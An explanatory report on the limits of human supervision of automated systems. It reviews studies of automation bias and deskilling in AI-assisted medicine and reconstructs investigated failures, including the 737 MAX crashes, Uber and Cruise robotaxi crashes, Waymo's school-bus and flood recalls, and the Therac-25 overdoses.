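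In both experiments, the AI made wrong suggestions. A missed finding is more like the failures that escape testing, because there is no prompt to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, if the effect is real, readers are more likely to miss a cancer when the AI has missed it than when they work alone. The two checks are then not independent, and multiplying their miss rates would understate the chance that both miss a cancer.

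Chatbots that give written diagnoses can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could all consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their reasoning, and those offered the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss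 on the flawed cases was probably about twice that.

People may over-rely on human advisers in the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on complex cases, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why, but together with the Pakistani trial it suggests that physicians have trouble telling when the program is right, which they need to do to supervise it.

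### What happens when the AI is switched off

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Researchers have had a chance to look for this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without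 AI.

The study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients included more men and were slightly younger. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had ordered the examination for more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

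The examinations with AI make the fall still harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 22.4% of examinations without AI in the same months and 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The doctors' own skill may have declined by more than the AI made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance.

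Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had practised for 28 years on average, and three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They knew when the AI was off, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on it had made them less motivated and focused without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and were at 36.3% after its removal. Their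 first and last rates did not differ significantly once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any drop in effort could have worn off. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so most of the loss may have been in small growths, which the Norwegian count leaves out. The inexperienced Norwegians also kept learning over the many months of the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The Polish situation is closer to that of a hospital whose AI suddenly fails without anybody noticing.

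### What interfaces, training and monitoring can do

Many of these experiments arguably test human supervision that is badly arranged. Alerts help drivers take back control faster, as does having practised a takeover before. A clear sound when the automation switches off should reduce mode confusion. But most of these remedies address failures that the designers already know about.

Monitoring drivers helps with inattention, and on the test track, reminders kept their eyes on the road. But a camera that tracks the eyes cannot detect whether a driver understands that the car will not brake, and the 28% did not understand this.

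The evidence on training is limited. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and it did not prevent automation bias. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial could not test whether the course reduced it. As for lost skills, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

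The best evidence for the defenders comes from breast screening in Sweden. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, had 44% less reading to do and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 with the usual reading).

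MASAI measured the total effect of AI support, so automation bias may well have occurred but been outweighed by the extra detections. This comparison matters most to patients, and it shows that laboratory results on wrong advice do not imply that AI support does harm overall. It is less relevant to unforeseen failures because the trial tested one AI system in one national programme. If an AI stopped recognising tumours on a new type of scanner, radiologists would be in the same situation as in the eye-tracking study, where having the AI made them perform worse.

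### What staged failures leave out

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and many will guess that something is about to happen. Failures are also far more common in experiments than in everyday use. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and on the test track the failure came after half an hour, while a driver on a real road might go a year without one. People who expect a failure watch more closely for it, so these experiments probably overestimate how often supervisors catch rare failures.

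Experiments can also make people less careful than they would be in real life, partly because nobody dies if a participant is careless. *Adaptive automation*, a driving study with runs of under six minutes on an empty track, scored people on a second task and acknowledged that this may have made them neglect the road more than they would in real life. In image studies, the share of diseased cases can also shift people's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they report a cancer when a reading list contains more cancers than usual.

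Researchers also get only one real surprise from each participant, because a driver who has had one takeover handles the next one faster. Seventy-six drivers are enough to show that many people fail, but too few to check a claim that supervisors miss one failure in a thousand.

Experimenters can stage only the failures they have imagined. The participants' surprise is real, so the findings about trust and attention probably also apply to failures that nobody has imagined. The share of failures people catch can't be generalized in this way, because it depends on how visible each failure is. A driver can see a garbage bag in the lane, but can't see that the car has misjudged the length of a bus. When an AI overlooks a tumour, the radiologist sees the same unmarked image as when there is nothing to find.

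## Transport failures that investigators have reconstructed

Accidents reveal failures that no one thought to test for. After a serious accident, investigators recover logs and recordings, question the people who built and supervised the system, and reconstruct what it did second by second. Their reports are so far the best source on how a failure happened, whether anyone had foreseen it, why tests missed it, and whether the repair worked.

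### The Boeing 737 MAX

The code behind the two 737 MAX crashes was hand-written and contained no learned components. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s. When the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), these engines made the nose rise too easily. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Pilots usually adjust the stabiliser themselves or leave it to the autopilot. MCAS adjusted it while they were flying by hand, and most pilots did not know MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

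The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, its automated flight-control software, used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

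According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether a single bad sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly. But Boeing's safety analysis rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the stabiliser's motor. That rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures would have forbidden the design.

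The tests missed the danger because they reproduced only part of the failure. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had moved the stabiliser in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the Lion Air flight, the fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to identify the problem amid several alarms. The House committee reported that even in the easier simulator test, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

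It was possible for pilots to respond as Boeing had assumed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely. But they had a third pilot in the cockpit, and a response that only some crews manage is not reliable enough for a safety analysis.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor. This fix still relied on pilots to correct the fault, which had just failed. The agency's own analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on it. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.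 The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A developmental program was driving the car, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

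The NTSB's 2019 report shows that the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The program classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the program discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road and often treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

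The program recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, then took no action for one second, as Uber had designed it to. Engineers had added the delay because false alarms were making the cars brake hard, and it gave the program time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Braking hard immediately would not have avoided Herzberg, but by a simple calculation it would have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to below 20 mph.

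The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own program was driving so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its braking system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

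People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, so Uber could have discovered this hazard without driving more miles, by asking what the program would do when someone did. The delay is a different kind of mistake, because Uber's engineers knew that the car would not brake and expected the operator to intervene. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This confirms the repair for this crash, but it is weak evidence that the software would handle other hazards, because the engineers already knew what it had to detect.

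### Who takes the blame, and where the risk came from

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

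The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly, because the operator had a real chance to prevent it, and watching a show while supervising a test car is hard to excuse. But Uber's design was unsound even though she was at fault. The company had given one person a monitoring job that people are known to do badly, removed the other safeguard and built in a delay that relied on her to act. If the operator is blamed, a company can replace her and keep everything else the same.

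Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, used the Tempe crash to develop a broader list of five sources of risk in autonomous systems. The examples below come from the NTSB's findings, and some could fit in more than one row.

| Source of risk | What it covers | Example from Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts of the system, including people, depend on each other | With Volvo's braking off, the operator was the only backup |
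| Organisational | How managers arrange and control the work | Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one |
| Technological | How the hardware and software behave | Each new classification erased the object's history |
| Epistemic | What people know, assume or overlook | The designers did not consider pedestrians outside crosswalks |
| Cultural | What people come to regard as normal | Operators got used to the car coping, and managers rarely checked whether they watched the road |

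An engineer who looked only at the third row would fix the tracking and send the car out again with a single supervisor who was likely to get bored. Macrae's list makes the other sources harder to overlook, but it does not show how much each one contributed, and its categories are so broad that they could fit almost any accident after the fact.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, responded wrongly after a crash. A human driver who hits someone is expected to stop, get out and look, but a robotaxi's response depends on its software.

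A human driver in the next lane hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the program had wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after a minor side impact. The program had also lost track of the woman, although one of the cameras still showed her legs. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

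Cruise had good reason to want its cars to pull over, since cities were complaining about robotaxis that stopped in traffic. Its engineers had foreseen crashes and blocked lanes, but they apparently had not provided for a person trapped under a car whose software had misidentified the type of crash. A standard emergency braking test would not reveal this gap, because the test ends when the car stops, and here the worst harm began afterwards.

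Road testing was also unlikely to reveal this failure. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a safety driver. At the estimated rates, the zero-failure formula gives a chance of about 5% to 39% that such a crash would occur in that distance.

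Under the updated software, a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind. Nobody learned how well that worked in service, because California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's encounters with stopped school buses are a better test of whether repairs work, because the company kept operating after its fix and the buses carried cameras. All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Children may be crossing in front of the bus, hidden from view.

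On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no one supervising it approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the case, lists only this incident. But the agency thought it very likely that there had been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

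Atlanta's public schools counted six cases of Waymo cars failing to stop for stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 from the start of the school year to late November. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating in Austin from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

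Waymo explained the fault in its December filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its program had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the program predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the program could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature then made the car drive on to clear the road.

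Waymo had built courtesy towards school buses into its design, but it did not foresee how the new prediction method would interact with that older feature. The company did not explain why its tests missed this. One plausible reason is that engineers judged the new method by how well it predicted traffic, and a better predictor can still trigger the wrong rule in another part of the program.

Monitoring in service found the problem. Waymo's engineers noticed in October that their cars were passing school buses more often, traced the cause and wrote a fix. The company installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event it later linked to the fault. In the new software, the goal of clearing the road no longer overrode the requirement to stay stopped. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles, and reported no collisions.

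Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect. But by 1 December, Austin had issued Waymo its 20th citation of the school year, according to an Austin spokesperson cited by CBS News. Education Week (2026) reported that the count had reached 23 by late January.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

One of the later cases was instead caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer. The Waymo car stopped for the bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and three others drove past the bus in the adjacent lane.

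The car's program then sent the assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, a fourth vehicle passed the bus before the assistant answered "No" and the car drove on. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that the passing traffic prompted the question. This is plausible, because other drivers' behaviour is normally useful evidence about whether a road is open, but the NTSB's preliminary account gives only the order of events.

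The task had passed from a human driver to a program, and then from the program to a person more than a thousand miles away. The November fix could not have helped, because it corrected how the program weighed two goals, and this time the program had received false information. The hazard was foreseeable. On 3 December, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance at school buses and the criteria by which an assistant could let a car proceed.

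An assistant who answers brief questions about distant streets will sometimes be wrong, and the design has no safeguard to stop one wrong "No" from releasing a car beside a loading school bus. Blaming the assistant for that would be easy, but it would make them another moral crumple zone. Waymo could require a second answer, or keep the car stationary for as long as its cameras detect a stop arm. Either change would leave more cars stuck behind buses that have finished loading, which is presumably why the company wanted a person to decide.

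### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall solved the problem. It said that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

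The published counts are hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement because they measure different things. The agency kept its total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the filing on the website Bot Mutiny.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Cases in Atlanta, May to 11 November 2025 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
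| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the recalled fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 19 | Violations in Austin, start of the school year to late November 2025 | KSAT |
| 20 | The same, to 1 December 2025 | CBS News |
| 23 | The same, to late January 2026 | Education Week |
| 8 | Austin citations listed in the recall query, with the total withheld | Bot Mutiny |

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, but Austin alone recorded 19 violations by late November, so at least seven of those had another cause, came after 14 November or never led to a citation. Any Atlanta case from before the August release must also have had another cause. This suggests that the recall addressed the largest problem with school buses but not the only one, even before the remote assistant's mistake.

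The 20th citation and the January incidents are better evidence that Waymo's fix failed than Austin's early complaint. The district wrote that five violations had occurred after Waymo reassured it about the software in a letter of 5 November, School Bus Fleet reported. But the update did not reach the last cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version.

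The two cities' published figures show about 25 incidents up to late November 2025 and only four more by late January. If most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, the agency must either know of many that the districts did not publicise or have left out many of the early ones.

A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the period after the repair covers most of a school year and the start of another, with a growing fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that NHTSA counted 20 incidents in ten school weeks before the repair and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most would have come afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. The repair would have helped but still been inadequate, because the law requires cars to stop for the bus every time.

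Waymo's claim of no citations since March is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car may never be cited for passing a bus that has no working camera.

The vehicle counts differ partly because NHTSA's figure of 2,000 in October 2025 was an estimate, while the 3,067 in the recall came from Waymo's own records. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of the older cars by then. All three figures count vehicles with the same software, whether or not they had passed a bus.

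### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The car had detected the water. Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that could be impassable.

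The cars detected the water but were programmed to go on, and Waymo did not explain why. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and most wet patches are harmless, so a rule suited to puddles may have been applied to deeper water. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness could have been present for four years before a flood exposed it.

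Waymo did not yet have a software fix, so it used weather monitoring and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on knowing about the flood in advance.

On 20 May a sudden storm flooded Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in standing water. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before the company's own triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo car. She said it got stuck three times and, at a flooded underpass, took the lane with more water although cars were getting through in the other. When the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main,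 which no forecast covers, Waymo did not answer, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026).

Waymo then temporarily suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. The Atlanta storm also caught human drivers and submerged several ordinary cars, so a stranded robotaxi does not prove that Waymo's cars handle floods worse than people do. In November 2026, Waymo also suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area after one robotaxi blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down in the water, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*.

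Waymo's failures at closed freeway lanes followed a similar pattern. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed, and it again restricted their operation while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Incidents continued, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Waymo issued a second recall over closed lanes the same month.

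In all three cases, Waymo responded quickly to the event that exposed the weakness, but related failures followed. Engineers can repair a known fault within days, but a car can still violate a requirement as broad as "stop for school buses" or "keep out of deep water" in many other ways.

### What single cases cannot establish

A well-documented accident proves that a failure is possible and often shows exactly how it happened, but it is much harder to estimate how likely the failure was or how obvious it should have been.

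Hindsight is one reason these failures are hard to judge fairly. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an episode had ended judged that ending more predictable than people who did not, and investigators always know the ending. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out between two stopped vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact, and the girl had minor injuries. A fair judgment of the car's speed depends on whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past that queue of cars on an ordinary morning when no child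 ran out, because 17 mph looks too fast to anyone who knows the girl was there.

The same problem arises in judging what people foresaw. Engineers on a large project ask thousands of questions about possible dangers, most of which never materialise. The 2015 email about a single sensor looked like a clear warning after the MAX crashes, but to judge whether Boeing ignored an unusually strong warning, we would have to compare the email with the other concerns engineers raised.

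Investigators also learn of only some failures. NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation because of a media report, and Austin's count comes from cameras on its buses. A city without such cameras could have the same problem and report nothing. Near misses leave less evidence than crashes, and failures that a supervisor corrects in time may leave almost none. The record therefore underrepresents the less visible failures that might have given warning.

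Much of the evidence also belongs to the company under investigation. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise's staff showed officials a video but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, and the company later admitted submitting a false report. The NTSB can demand records and check them against other evidence, but someone reading a recall filing mostly has the manufacturer's account.

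Finally, a single case doesn't show how often a system fails, because it doesn't include how many times the system faced the same situation. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, and that number matters more than any of the published counts. Twenty-three violations would mean the cars failed about once in 43 encounters if there were 1,000 encounters, but about once in 4,300 if there were 100,000. Fleet crash rates per mile cannot replace this figure, because most miles include no school bus. Until Waymo or NHTSA publishes the number of encounters, outsiders cannot check the claim that the cars now stop for buses more reliably than human drivers do.

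## Medical failures that investigators have reconstructed

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven. No official body investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, so the fullest account comes from two academics, Leveson and Turner. Their *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

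### How fast typing caused an overdose

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing electrons at a target. The X-rays then passed through a filter that evened them out but absorbed most of them, so X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron mode. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam for X-ray treatment, or a set of magnets that spread the electrons over a safe area for electron treatment. If the machine fired the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

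In the older Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks stopped the beam from switching on in such a state. AECL decided not to copy all of these into the Therac-25 and relied largely on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, starting from the code of the even older Therac-6.

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". The other entries were correct, so she pressed return several times to accept them and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The display also showed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did after a pause.

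The man had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator did not know this because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The man's doctor had prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

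The fault was in how the program handled the operator's edits. It stored the chosen mode in a variable with two parts. One task used the first part to position the turntable, while another used the second to look up the beam settings and then spent about eight seconds setting several bending magnets. The program was supposed to check for edits throughout this time, but a mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. If the operator changed the mode after that and finished within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The program apparently never checked that the turntable position matched the beam settings.

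The display was wrong because the radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, which then gave a low reading. The operator therefore could not recognise the overdose from her screen. She had also learned to ignore malfunctions, since the machine produced so many harmless ones. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error. They found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription. An AECL engineer who tried the same steps could not make the machine fail until Hager told him to type faster.

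### Why the same fault had only blown fuses

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class arrived, and then the problem stopped for months. After hearing about Tyler, he found that certain ways of editing a prescription caused it. The error put the machine into a dangerous state, but the hardware circuits prevented the beam from switching on.

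The Therac-20's record was therefore evidence about the code and the interlocks together, and it could have misled anyone who took it as evidence that the code alone was safe. AECL had kept only the code, and its quality assurance manager apparently did not even know that the new machine used routines from the Therac-20. The blown fuses were an unusually good warning of an unforeseen failure, but the people in Chicago saw them as a nuisance.

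Engineers could have protected patients from the timing fault without foreseeing it. They already knew that the beam and the turntable could be mismatched, since this is the basic hazard of any machine with two modes. An interlock that detects the mismatch works whether the cause is an operator typing quickly, a broken switch or a fault nobody has thought of.

### What AECL's tests and risk analysis left out

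The quality assurance manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned said he meant "2,700 hours of use". By the zero-failure formula, that many hours without a dangerous failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 900 hours. Even that estimate assumes that testers used the machine as operators would in a clinic. Someone still learning the controls would seldom correct a prescription within eight seconds, so the failure became more likely as operators gained experience. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident.

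AECL's risk analysis of March 1983 used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a hazard and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analysts left out remaining software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They still included a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 1 in 100 billion, and put the probability of selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Both apparently covered only hardware faults, although safety depended mostly on the software.

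Such numbers also made it harder to recognize injuries that the machines had caused. In July 1985, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, displayed "no dose" while it burned a woman's hip, and the operator pressed "P" four times. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch arrangement and claimed that the new version was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the hospital staff doubted that the machine had caused it, partly because of this claim. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

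In January 1987, a different programming error caused another patient at Yakima to receive an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment, while a mirror for aligning the patient was still in the beam's path.

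AECL had by then been working for months on repairs for the Tyler fault. It had first sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch contacts. The letter did not mention the danger. After the second Yakima accident, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that the agency could not possibly find all the ways the software might fail. The FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. The final plan also included an independent circuit to cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985, before four of the six overdoses.

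### How a boy received 39 times his dose

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. They wrote that most accidents with computers came from mistakes in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation the program should have handled. The overdose of Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare immune disease, fits this more common pattern better. He entered a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital in July 2013 for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

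Garcia was due to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra, containing 160 milligrams of the ingredient that doctors use to set the dose. A junior doctor had entered the order by body weight, and a pharmacist asked her to correct the dose to 160 milligrams. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* explains that she typed "160", but the system kept the unit from her earlier entry, milligrams per kilogram. Garcia weighed about 85 pounds, or 38.6 kilograms, according to O'Reilly's *The Patient*, a chapter of Wachter's book. The order therefore came to about 6,200 milligrams, or 38½ tablets.

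The doctor entered the right number but did not realise how the computer would interpret it. This is another case of mode confusion, which The Incidental Economist's *Our safer, yet imperfect, automated systems* compares to typing a password with caps lock on.

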